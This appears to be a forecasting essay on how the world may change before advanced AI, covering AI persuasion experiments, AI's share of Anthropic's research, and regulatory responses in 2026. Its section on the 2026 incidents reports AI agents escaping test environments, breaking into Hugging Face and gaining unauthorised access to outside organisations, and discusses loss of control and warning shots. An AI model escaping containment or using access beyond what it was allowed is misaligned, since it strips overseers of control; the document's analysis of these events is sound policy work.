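Persuasion is a good test of the argument because it matters in politics and doesn't require advanced AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI systems with several kinds of human persuader. The experiments ran between October 2025 and May 2026 and involved 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI systems included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and some older models.

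In the experiments on political attitudes, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a persuader, and rated it again. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a human or an AI persuader and didn't tell them which. A control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

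| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three of the debaters were coached for another eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. They improved by about one point, too little to distinguish from chance.

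AI's advantage came mainly from writing a lot very quickly. It averaged 294 words a message and replied in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted AI to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. Across groups, the number of claims a persuader made predicted persuasion better than the number of *accurate* claims did, and participants could barely tell when a persuader's claims were inaccurate. This makes it harder to hope that an epistemics-first path will make people better informed by default.

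In the last experiment, AI and professional fundraisers asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence relative to the control group, and the fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence, so AI was more than three times as effective.

These results show that AI weaker than advanced AI can beat skilled humans at persuasion, an important task. Its effect on the world is much less clear, partly because most of the persuasion wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, 2,782 of them re-rated the political proposals, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. Neither AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and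 a half months after the first.

Reaching people is another obstacle. The political conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers paid people to take part. If a campaign got 5% of an electorate to have one such conversation, and the effect months later was the same 1.9 points, the average attitude across the electorate would move by less than 0.1 points. A rival campaign with similar AI might cancel even that. But people might talk to a chatbot every day for years, and nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

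Political campaigns reportedly already use AI to exchange text messages with voters. A planner whose work depends on public opinion should take AI persuasion seriously now, especially since the companies that supply the systems can decide which positions their AI will argue for. But the experiments don't show that AI has changed the outcome of an election or the way a country governs itself.

### How much of AI research does AI do?

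Early changes to AI research would matter most for the timing of advanced AI, but AI research is also where capability tests are least informative about AI's effects. CORE-Bench, for example, tests whether an AI system can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and achieved nearly perfect scores fifteen months later. The company acknowledges that such tests can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development.

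Evidence from inside the companies used to be limited. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the work of an entry-level researcher. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the company's case depended mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, because most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the model.

In September, Anthropic published a more systematic measure, the R&D Automation Index, which runs from AL0, where AI is not involved, to AL5, where AI does everything without a human. As Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains, AI "collaborates" at AL3, doing large parts of a task under close human direction, and "leads" at AL4, doing most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.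 More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

To build the index, Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from internal records of July 2026 and organised them into a tree of 542 categories and subcategories, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude gave the ratings. If Claude tends to overrate AI's contribution, both steps could share that bias. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges this risk and the lack of a standard method. The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is large enough that some real change is very likely, but the exact figure is much less certain.

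A large share of the work also doesn't imply an equally large gain in speed. If AI makes a fraction *p* of the work *s* times as fast and everything else takes as long as before, the whole job goes

1 / (1 − p + p/s)

times as fast. This is Amdahl's law. If Claude did a quarter of the work instantly and the other three quarters took as long as ever, research would go only 1/0.75, or about 1.33, times as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes this happening at Anthropic, where people couldn't review code as quickly as Claude wrote it.

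According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it didn't yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI. Claude led about a quarter of the work that month.

In November, METR estimated that the pace of progress had doubled, and attributed most of the increase to AI. The estimate helped persuade the AI Futures Project to shorten its timelines. METR's researchers had access to internal data and interviewed Anthropic's staff. According to Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025 and gave a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

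This and Anthropic's August statement could both be true, because they make different comparisons. Anthropic compared its speed with what it would be without AI, while METR compared it with the speed of an earlier period. Suppose Anthropic used to make one unit of progress a year and now makes two, and AI accounts for 0.6 of the extra unit. Without AI, the company would be making 1.4 units, so its research is twice as fast as before, but AI makes it only about 1.4 times as fast. The situation may also have changed between August and November.

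The estimate of a twofold increase is also shaky. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a blog post about the Claude Mythos Preview model released in April 2026, notes that Anthropic's estimates of the recent acceleration in its capability scores ranged from 1.86 to 4.28 times. Outsiders can't fully check METR's work because Anthropic removed parts of the report. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the missing details were commercially sensitive and might help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the research but said it was hard to say exactly how much. He also said METR had concluded that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own.

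Despite these doubts, AI well short of advanced AI has greatly changed how Anthropic's researchers work in less than a year. This is good evidence for the argument from weaker systems in one industry, but we can't infer much from it about other industries, because AI companies have unusual advantages in adopting AI. Their staff understand it, their work is already on computers, and they can use new models before anyone else. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from a research centre at Georgetown University, says that companies often use new models for their own research before releasing them. AI research could therefore already be speeding up while the world still looked ordinary to people outside these companies, much as on Forethought's silent path.

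Faster AI research could prevent some changes from happening before advanced AI arrives. If research goes twice as fast, progress that would have taken four years takes two, but a hospital that needs four years to adopt a new system still needs four. The hospital would then have changed less by the time advanced AI arrived than if research hadn't sped up. So someone designing safety checks for AI companies should already plan for laboratories where AI does much of the work, while someone planning for hospitals may have less reason to expect a transformation before advanced AI.

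## How governments, companies and the public react as advanced AI approaches

Laws, budgets and the people in charge can change because people *expect* advanced AI, even if weaker systems have done little so far. A parliament can pass a law about AI without using any, because its members only have to believe that the technology is dangerous or valuable, whereas a hospital has to adopt AI before AI changes how it works.

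Reactions to AI depend less than wars do on how many years pass, because signs of AI progress prompt them, and those signs can accumulate in two years or in twenty. But a short wait may leave too little time to react. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021 but could not enforce its rules for the most capable models until August 2026. If convincing signs appear only six months before advanced AI, a law that takes five years will be too late.

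Reactions to AI can also push out the people a plan relies on. Suppose a plan needs a minister, a regulator and three company heads to stay in post for two years. If each has a 10% chance of leaving in any year, independently of the others, the chance that all five stay for both years is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If alarm about AI doubles the yearly chance of leaving to 20%, the chance that all five stay falls to 0.8^10, or about 11%. These rates are invented, but they show how quickly a plan that depends on particular people can fail.

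### Attention, money and warning shots

Kokotajlo writes that public attention to AI could rise after an impressive demonstration or a bad accident, or fall because of other news or evidence that AI is less dangerous or less imminent. More attention could lead to more safety work, but also to panic or a movement for AI rights. He adds that if attention rises and AGI doesn't follow soon, people may become disillusioned. A bill that would pass while the public is anxious about AI might then fail three years later, just before advanced AI arrives.

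Investment could also rise or fall. Major nations might begin megaprojects to build AGI, or they might come to see it as immoral or dangerous, as happened with human cloning and nuclear rockets. Kokotajlo expected that a rush to build AGI could bring advanced AI sooner and leave safety with a smaller share of the money. A rush might also leave less spare computing hardware for a finished system to spread onto, which could make its arrival less sudden.

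Two other entries are about evidence. A "harbinger" is an event that convinces at least a relevant minority that advanced AGI is near. A "warning shot" is a convincing real-world case of an AI system pursuing something its developers didn't intend. An AI that proved a famous theorem might be a harbinger without suggesting any danger, and a clumsy AI that deliberately sabotaged its owner's files might be a warning shot without suggesting that AGI was close. The difference matters for planning because a harbinger would help safety researchers concentrate on the kind of AI that is coming, while a warning shot would show them how AI systems go wrong and might persuade others to help.

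Kokotajlo also thought the balance between governments and companies could shift. Governments might nationalise AI companies and merge them, or they might ignore AI or become less competent. Another actor, such as a religion, a criminal organisation or a single unusual person, might become important instead. If a government took over an AI company, a researcher who had spent years persuading that company to adopt a safety test would have to start again with a defence ministry.

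### Why the best ways to influence AI change

If the actors change, the best ways to influence them may change too. Kokotajlo suggested that the most effective strategies could change in how reliable, conventional and easy to find they are. His example of an unconventional strategy was writing Harry Potter fan fiction that illustrates rational thinking and inspires teenagers to work on AI safety.

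His main argument compares influencing advanced AI to investing in the stock market. So many well-informed people look for underpriced stocks that few bargains remain, and standard advice is hard to beat. Where few people compete, someone who reasons cleverly and carefully can find strategies vastly better than the usual ones. As advanced AI gets closer, more people will probably try to influence it, so good strategies will become common, better ones will be harder to find, and searching for them will be less worthwhile.

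This requires the newcomers to be genuinely trying and to have fairly accurate beliefs. If propaganda and polarisation make people worse at finding the truth, the market could become *less* efficient as more people enter it. A burst of new technology just before AGI could also create opportunities for people who notice them early.

Kokotajlo also pointed out that exceptional people matter much more in some activities than in others. A great mathematician achieves far more than an average one, but nobody is much better than average at voting. If the course of AI came to depend on elections more than on research ideas, a few brilliant people would have a smaller share of the influence over it.

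The market argument is convincing about the search for clever strategies, but it doesn't show that each person's work will achieve less. Suppose two groups have equal influence over a ministry that has a 1% chance of acting on AI. Each group's work is then worth a 0.5% chance of action. If fifty groups later share that influence equally, but the ministry's chance of acting has risen to 30%, each group's work is worth a 0.6% chance, slightly more than before despite the far more crowded field.

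People can now help with AI oversight in some conventional ways that would have been unavailable in 2020. The AI Office, which supervises makers of general-purpose AI models for the European Commission, has opened complaint and whistleblower tools, according to the lawyer Andreas Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. An employee who thinks a company is hiding an incident can report it to a regulator instead of a journalist. The Commission also has a scientific panel on AI, made up mostly of academics who serve renewable 24-month terms. Researchers can now do something useful without an unconventional plan, by joining the panel or briefing its members.

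Other opportunities to influence policy are brief. On 4 October 2026, President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI, which his administration prefers to call "super intelligence". According to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the group will consult companies, public interest groups and religious organisations, and report within 120 days. A study that takes a year will be finished too late to inform that report.

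### The 2026 incidents as a warning shot

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. More than 700 agents joined the attack, according to the Portuguese news report *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (ECO, 2026). Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In September, Google said that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test (Soares, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026).

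These incidents come close to what Kokotajlo meant by a warning shot. They happened in the real world, and since three companies reported similar trouble, they are hard to blame on one company's carelessness. In response, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a pause so that safety research could catch up. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the idea.

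It is less clear that all the incidents show AI systems pursuing unintended goals. Google's model reportedly guessed credentials that it believed the test allowed it to use. An AI that misjudges the limits of its task needs a different remedy from one that knowingly ignores them. A government that saw the incidents only as security mistakes might demand better-isolated test environments and leave the rest of AI development alone.

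The executives' support for a slowdown also did not commit anyone to slowing down. Hamish Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Soares that even staff at AI companies feel powerless to control the pace of AI development. If he is right, anyone whose plan relies on sympathetic employees needs to identify which of them could delay a release.

The incidents are weaker evidence that advanced AI is near, since breaking into computers is only one kind of skilled work. But officials were thinking about how soon it might arrive as well as its dangers. When the Commission called a special meeting of its scientific panel on 9 October, the agenda covered both loss of control and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems.

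### What European regulators can now do

The EU passed the AI Act in 2024, two years before the attack on Hugging Face, and the Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The incidents gave the AI Office a reason to use these powers.

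So far the AI Office has requested information from makers of general-purpose models, sending its first formal requests on 24 August. Constantin (2026), relaying another outlet's report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, writes that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient. On 6 November the AI Office asked both companies how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe.

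Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told ECO and other reporters that companies do report incidents, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. This is a serious weakness, because a regulator that learns of a danger too late can do little with its power to restrict the model.

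Lawyers also dispute what the AI Act covers. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* explains that the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, though not testing in real-world conditions. Many experts therefore doubt that it covers these incidents. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* replied that the rules don't apply during testing but do once a model gets out and affects the EU market.

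If the official is right, the Commission can act after a model escapes, but it might still have no authority over one that stays inside the laboratory. A company could build and test advanced AI long before selling it, so a plan that has to work by the time the capability first exists might not be able to rely on the Commission.

Staff and politics limit the AI Office further. Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, reported before the new powers took effect that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. According to ZDFheute's *Sorge vor Künstlicher Intelligenz*, a German overview of the EU's options, the office has sent more than 30 requests for information, but a full procedure usually takes months or years, and nobody in Brussels is currently discussing a market ban. An EU official admitted that Europe's dependence on the United States influences enforcement. Based on OpenAI's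 2025 figures, the largest possible fine for the company would be a little under €400 million. That is three per cent of annual revenue, or about eleven days' worth, which may not be enough to make a company give up a lead over its rivals.

### Promises in Washington

The main American response was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed on 29 September. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), another law firm's briefing, the companies promised four layers of control:

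- internal controls that monitor models during training and use
- an internal team that checks those controls
- outside auditors
- an independent committee of the board that reviews the audits and enforces repairs

The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding".

On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed that the companies would form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The commitment on board committees is softer, since the companies "will aim to" have them meet by the same January date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The dates are useful because outsiders can check whether the companies meet some of them. But if an auditor finds a serious problem and the company releases the model anyway, the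 accord provides no remedy beyond the company's own board.

The promises might gain some legal force indirectly. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, can act against companies that deceive the public, and it is already investigating several AI companies. A company that falsely claimed to have commissioned an outside audit could face FTC action. But it could probably avoid this by openly dropping its promise of an audit, so enforcement would protect the public more from false claims than from dangerous models.

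The US government has also considered turning the voluntary accord into binding regulation, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. If it did, the auditors would matter much more. Planners could prepare by working out now what an auditor should measure, which would be useful even if the accord stays voluntary.

### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have begun to discuss the risks regularly. In September they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks were meant to help the two countries share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control and set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious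 incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The agreement's scope is unclear, because his remarks in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) refer to both "any military decisions" and "major" military actions. A drone choosing a single target would fall under "any military decisions" but might not count as a "major" action.

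The Chinese state news agency's account is vaguer still. It says Xi called on the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Neither statement includes a way for one country to check what the other is doing. Treaty drafters now have a regular meeting at which to propose such checks, but the countries haven't agreed to limit what they build.

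They also continue to compete. Trump used the same summit to oppose global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. In 2026 the same governments were trying both to get ahead and to manage the dangers, whereas Kokotajlo, in his entry on investment, imagined a rush towards AGI or away from it.

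Some announcements deserve little weight until governments act on them. According to TVN24's Polish report *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*, Trump said after the summit that he would forbid American companies to build data centres abroad, but admitted that he hadn't yet discussed it with his advisers. A planner who treated this as settled policy could easily waste months.

### Are different people in charge?

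A sceptic could accept all these events and still say that the same companies and governments make the important decisions. A few companies choose what to train and release, and the US and Chinese governments still matter most. One way to test this is to ask who could now stop an AI company against its will.

| Measure | Could it block a release? | Could it block training? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, within the EU | Doubtful, because of the exemption for research and testing |
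| White House accord | No, unless the company's own board acts | No, unless the company's own board acts |
| US–China dialogue | No | No |
| US chip restrictions | Not directly | They could slow training in China |

By this test, the sceptic is mostly right about the United States. The accord gives no outsider a veto, so a plan that needed the cooperation of OpenAI or Anthropic before 2026 still needs it. The sceptic's case is weaker in Europe, where the Commission can legally keep a model off a large market. But the Commission hasn't done so, and it had neither found a breach nor imposed a penalty when Hardwareluxx reported on the dispute.

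Individuals have changed more than institutions. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* notes that the Republican Party suffered losses in the midterm elections. The chief executive of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, resigned abruptly less than two months after the company joined the accord, but Nvidia still took part in the December meeting about it. Someone dealing with Nvidia could continue to rely on its written commitment after he left, but would have to replace a good relationship with him by building a new one.

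Only a few months have passed since the incidents, so more substantial changes may still follow. The Super Intelligence Force's report is due around the start of February 2027, and members of the European Parliament from four political groups have asked for a law on who pays when AI causes harm. These efforts could also fail if attention fades, as Kokotajlo warned.

The speed of reactions in 2026 suggests what could happen in the last year before advanced AI. The White House obtained its accord within about three months of the Hugging Face attack, but couldn't enforce it. The AI Office, the FTC and the Commerce Department took the actions that had legal force, all using powers they already had. If advanced AI comes with little warning, governments will probably have to rely on existing powers again. Planners should therefore find out what each agency can already order, and anyone who wants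 governments to be able to do more should try to get the necessary laws passed before the emergency.

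## Reasons to plan for a world much like today's

There are four main reasons to plan for a world much like today's. Advanced AI may arrive so soon that little else has time to change. AI may improve so quickly just before then that weaker systems have little effect first. People and institutions may be slow to adopt those weaker systems. Finally, a familiar world may be the most useful one to analyse even if it isn't the most likely.

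The arguments about time, takeoff and diffusion predict continuity, while the argument about usefulness only supports continuity as a working assumption.

### Little time and a fast takeoff

If advanced AI arrives within a year or two, as the shortest forecasts suggest, most institutions won't have time to change much. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, compares the world at three possible dates for the full automation of AI research.

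| AI research fully automated by the end of | Who is likely to be ahead | How far AI has spread |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | One of today's leading US companies | Little use by governments or by industries other than software |
| 2035 | Probably the US, possibly China; new companies or a government project may have overtaken today's leaders | A decade of use at today's level or higher |
| 2045 | The US or China, about equally likely | Deep integration into the economy and society |

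Forethought also expects no binding international agreements about transformative AI in 2027. The note relies on judgment, not a model of how technology spreads, but its description of 2027 is plausible because so little time is left. Governments that hadn't begun drafting a treaty by January 2026 were unlikely to have one in force by the end of 2027.

The argument from fast takeoff is different because it can hold no matter how long the wait is. Suppose advanced AI arrives in 2045, and AI good enough to run a tax office without constant supervision arrives only in 2044. Tax offices in 2045 will then work much as they would have without that AI. But nineteen years of elections, wars and inventions will have happened. A fast takeoff therefore protects a plan only against changes that AI causes.

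A strong version of the takeoff argument is already false, because weaker systems have changed how AI companies do research, and break-ins by AI agents have prompted regulators to act. But weaker systems may still change little outside a few industries and government offices. That depends largely on how fast people adopt new technology.

### The case that AI will spread slowly

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for slow diffusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They call AI "normal" because they expect it to transform the economy and society over decades, as earlier technologies did, and think people can stay in control of it. The term doesn't imply that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

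They divide progress into four stages. Invention produces new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social process through which its use spreads. Diffusion can require new laws, new habits and changes in how firms are organised.

A breakthrough can speed up invention and leave the other stages almost as slow as before. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve with practice, but mistakes on the road can kill people, so developers could expand the practice only gradually, and development has taken more than two decades. Organisations also keep much of their knowledge in their employees' heads, so an AI product may have to learn it separately at each organisation.

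Caution can be sensible, as an example from medicine shows. The software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it partly relied on the diagnosis it was supposed to make. A hospital that used this tool has good reason to spend a long time testing the next one.

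Narayanan and Kapoor also rely on the history of electricity. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power barely affected productivity statistics. Electrified factories became much more efficient only after their owners had also redesigned them around production lines, given workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained people.

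Steam also took time to produce economic gains. The IMF (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that these gains came only after 1830. One reason was that steam-powered industries were a small part of the economy at first. If an industry makes up 2% of the economy and grows by an extra 10% a year, it adds only 0.2 percentage points to total growth.

These cases show that a very useful technology can take decades to yield benefits. But AI may be easier to adopt, because an office worker can open a chatbot on a computer she already owns, while a factory owner in 1900 had to buy motors and rearrange the building. We can partly estimate how much easier from existing data.

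### How fast are people adopting AI?

The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) calls AI's adoption speed unprecedented. It says that 40% of US employees reported using AI at work, up from 20% in 2023, and that AI reached adoption rates in two years that took the internet about five. ChatGPT is also often said to have had 100 million users within two months of its launch.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the number of people using AI matters less than how much they use it. A study from August 2024 found that 40% of US adults used generative AI, but that this came to only 0.5–3.5% of work hours. It estimated the gain in labour productivity at 0.125–0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI made people about a quarter more productive during the hours they used it. Most of the potential effect therefore depended on people using it more.

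In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor add that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can give hundreds of millions of people a new ability overnight, but they may not use it. Nearly a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. Most American doctors said they used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

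These figures are old by AI standards, but newer ones show a similar gap between use and effects. The US Census Bureau asks firms whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. The share that said yes rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and economist Alex Tabarrok discussed in August 2026. But a firm where one person drafts emails with a chatbot gives the same "yes" as a firm that has reorganised around AI.

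If the share keeps rising by half a percentage point a month, it will reach 34% in two years and 50% in a little under five. But new technologies often follow an S-shaped curve, with growth that starts slowly, speeds up and then slows again. Fitting a logistic curve, the standard version, to the same two figures gives 37% in two years and 50% in about three and a half. Two data points are a weak basis for any curve. Still, most firms will answer no in two years under either projection, so the difference hardly matters to someone who expects advanced AI by then.

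Averages also hide large differences between firms. *The emerging AI 'revolution tranquille' in America* (2025) found that large firms and knowledge-intensive industries were far ahead in adopting AI, while most builders, wholesalers and small businesses had not begun. McKinsey reported in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

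Even in software, the industry where AI is most useful, some of the gains may be lost between writing code and getting people to use it. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match. Somebody still has to test the code, decide what is worth building and find people who want it.

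Evidence on jobs is more disputed. In an August 2026 update to their "Canaries" study of payroll records, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford reported that employment of 22–25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement of workers.

Critics point out that technology firms had over-hired during the pandemic and that interest rates rose in 2022, at about the time ChatGPT appeared. Either could have hurt young programmers even if AI had no effect. The Stanford researchers compare jobs more and less exposed to AI within the same firm, which accounts for shocks that affect a whole firm equally but doesn't fully account for a firm having hired too many programmers in particular. The Yale Budget Lab looked at the whole US labour market in 2025 and found no discernible disruption since ChatGPT's release.

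The Stanford and Yale findings could both be right. If young workers in exposed jobs made up 1% of the workforce, a 19% fall in their employment would reduce total employment by only about 0.2%. Someone who runs a training scheme for new programmers should already expect a changed job market, even though someone forecasting national unemployment might see nothing unusual.

The lack of large economic effects doesn't prove that AI will spread slowly, either. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that it also fits the early part of a productivity J-curve, when firms spend time and money reorganising before they see the benefits. McKinsey's flat 37% is what we would expect if AI agents were disappointing, but also if the firms now scaling them up were a year or two from getting results. The figures do show that most of the economy has changed little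 so far.

### Replies to *AI as Normal Technology*

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. His main disagreement is about recursive self-improvement. He expects AI systems to begin improving AI in a loop within 2 to 10 years, and he expects that loop to produce systems so capable that Narayanan and Kapoor's claims about AI's limits become irrelevant.

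In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that an AI can't remove obstacles outside itself by improving its own design. A brilliant AI chemist, for example, would still have to wait for a drug trial to finish. They also admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

*Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the dispute, traces it to a disagreement about where AI progress happens. In *AI 2027*, a company develops superintelligent AI in a laboratory, in relative isolation. Narayanan and Kapoor think progress requires repeated feedback between research and real-world use, so slow adoption also slows research.

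Others argue that capable AI would help people adopt it, because a system that learns on the job and adapts to each organisation, as a good new employee does, could remove many of the usual barriers. This is a serious objection to the claim that advanced AI will take decades to have large effects. It is a much weaker objection to the claim that AI will spread slowly before advanced AI arrives, because a system that can start work in any office as easily as a skilled person is probably advanced AI already.

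The two sides agree on much of this in a joint statement published in November 2025, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Both accept that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI", which can do virtually everything people can do, equally well, faster and more cheaply. Until then, they expect industries to hand over tasks gradually as they become convinced that AI is reliable. Both sides also agree that the result would not be normal at all if strong AGI were developed and deployed within the next decade.

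They also agreed that the world of early 2029 would probably look basically like today's. The *AI 2027* team only barely held this view, and its timelines have since become much shorter, so the 2029 date should no longer be quoted as a consensus. The shared view that AI will diffuse gradually before strong AGI doesn't depend on that date. However, the *AI 2027* team thinks AI might stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI, especially if there is a long gap between AI that matches top humans at many jobs and AI that matches them at nearly all jobs.

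Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. That prediction already looks doubtful, because AI clearly beat professional fundraisers in the donation experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues. Giving up a few pence is a very mild test of acting against one's interests, and the result doesn't show how quickly charities will use such systems. Still, the experiment is a reason to trust Narayanan and Kapoor's essay more on diffusion than on the limits of AI's abilities.

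*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 LessWrong post, suggests that the original essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may well explain some of its readership, but it isn't evidence about how fast AI will spread.

### Slow diffusion cuts both ways

Slow diffusion makes the world change less each year, but it also lengthens the wait for advanced AI if progress depends on real-world use, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe. They expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

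How different the world is when advanced AI arrives depends on the yearly rate of change multiplied by the number of years. Suppose weaker AI changes institutions by 3 units a year on a fast path that lasts three years, and by 1 unit a year on a slow path that lasts twenty. The total is 9 units on the fast path and 20 on the slow one. So people who think everything about AI will be slow should expect a less familiar world when advanced AI arrives than people who think everything will be fast. Expecting a familiar world requires believing both that AI will diffuse slowly and that laboratories can build advanced AI without waiting for that diffusion.

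| | Weaker AI spreads slowly | Weaker AI spreads quickly |
|---|---|---|
| **Advanced AI comes soon** | Much like today's world | Changed by AI, but otherwise familiar |
| **Advanced AI takes decades** | Changed by decades of events and gradual use of AI | Changed the most |

Fast progress in AI research and slow adoption elsewhere seem compatible, although Narayanan and Kapoor warn in their guide that people who mix their worldview with that of *AI 2027* risk ending up with an inconsistent hodgepodge. A company could automate its own research while hospitals and courts were still deciding whether to trust last year's model. *AI 2027* also combines fast progress in the laboratory with gradual diffusion until shortly before strong AGI.

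Slow diffusion also makes it less urgent to have everything ready when the capability first exists, because if large effects take decades to follow, courts and legislatures will have many chances to shape them. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people should worry less about how fast AI's abilities develop and work more on how society deploys them.

This is reassuring about unemployment caused by AI, which requires employers to adopt it, but less so about dangers that don't depend on customers using it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so while OpenAI was testing them. Planners worried about AI escaping from a laboratory can't rely on slow adoption by hospitals and law firms to give them extra time.

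### Karnofsky's nearcasting

The remaining argument applies even if the world changes. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, proposed nearcasting in 2022 because he found it hard to say which actions would help. Many actions that would help under one theory of how AI will develop would do harm under another, and choosing between theories is even harder when advanced AI might be decades away.

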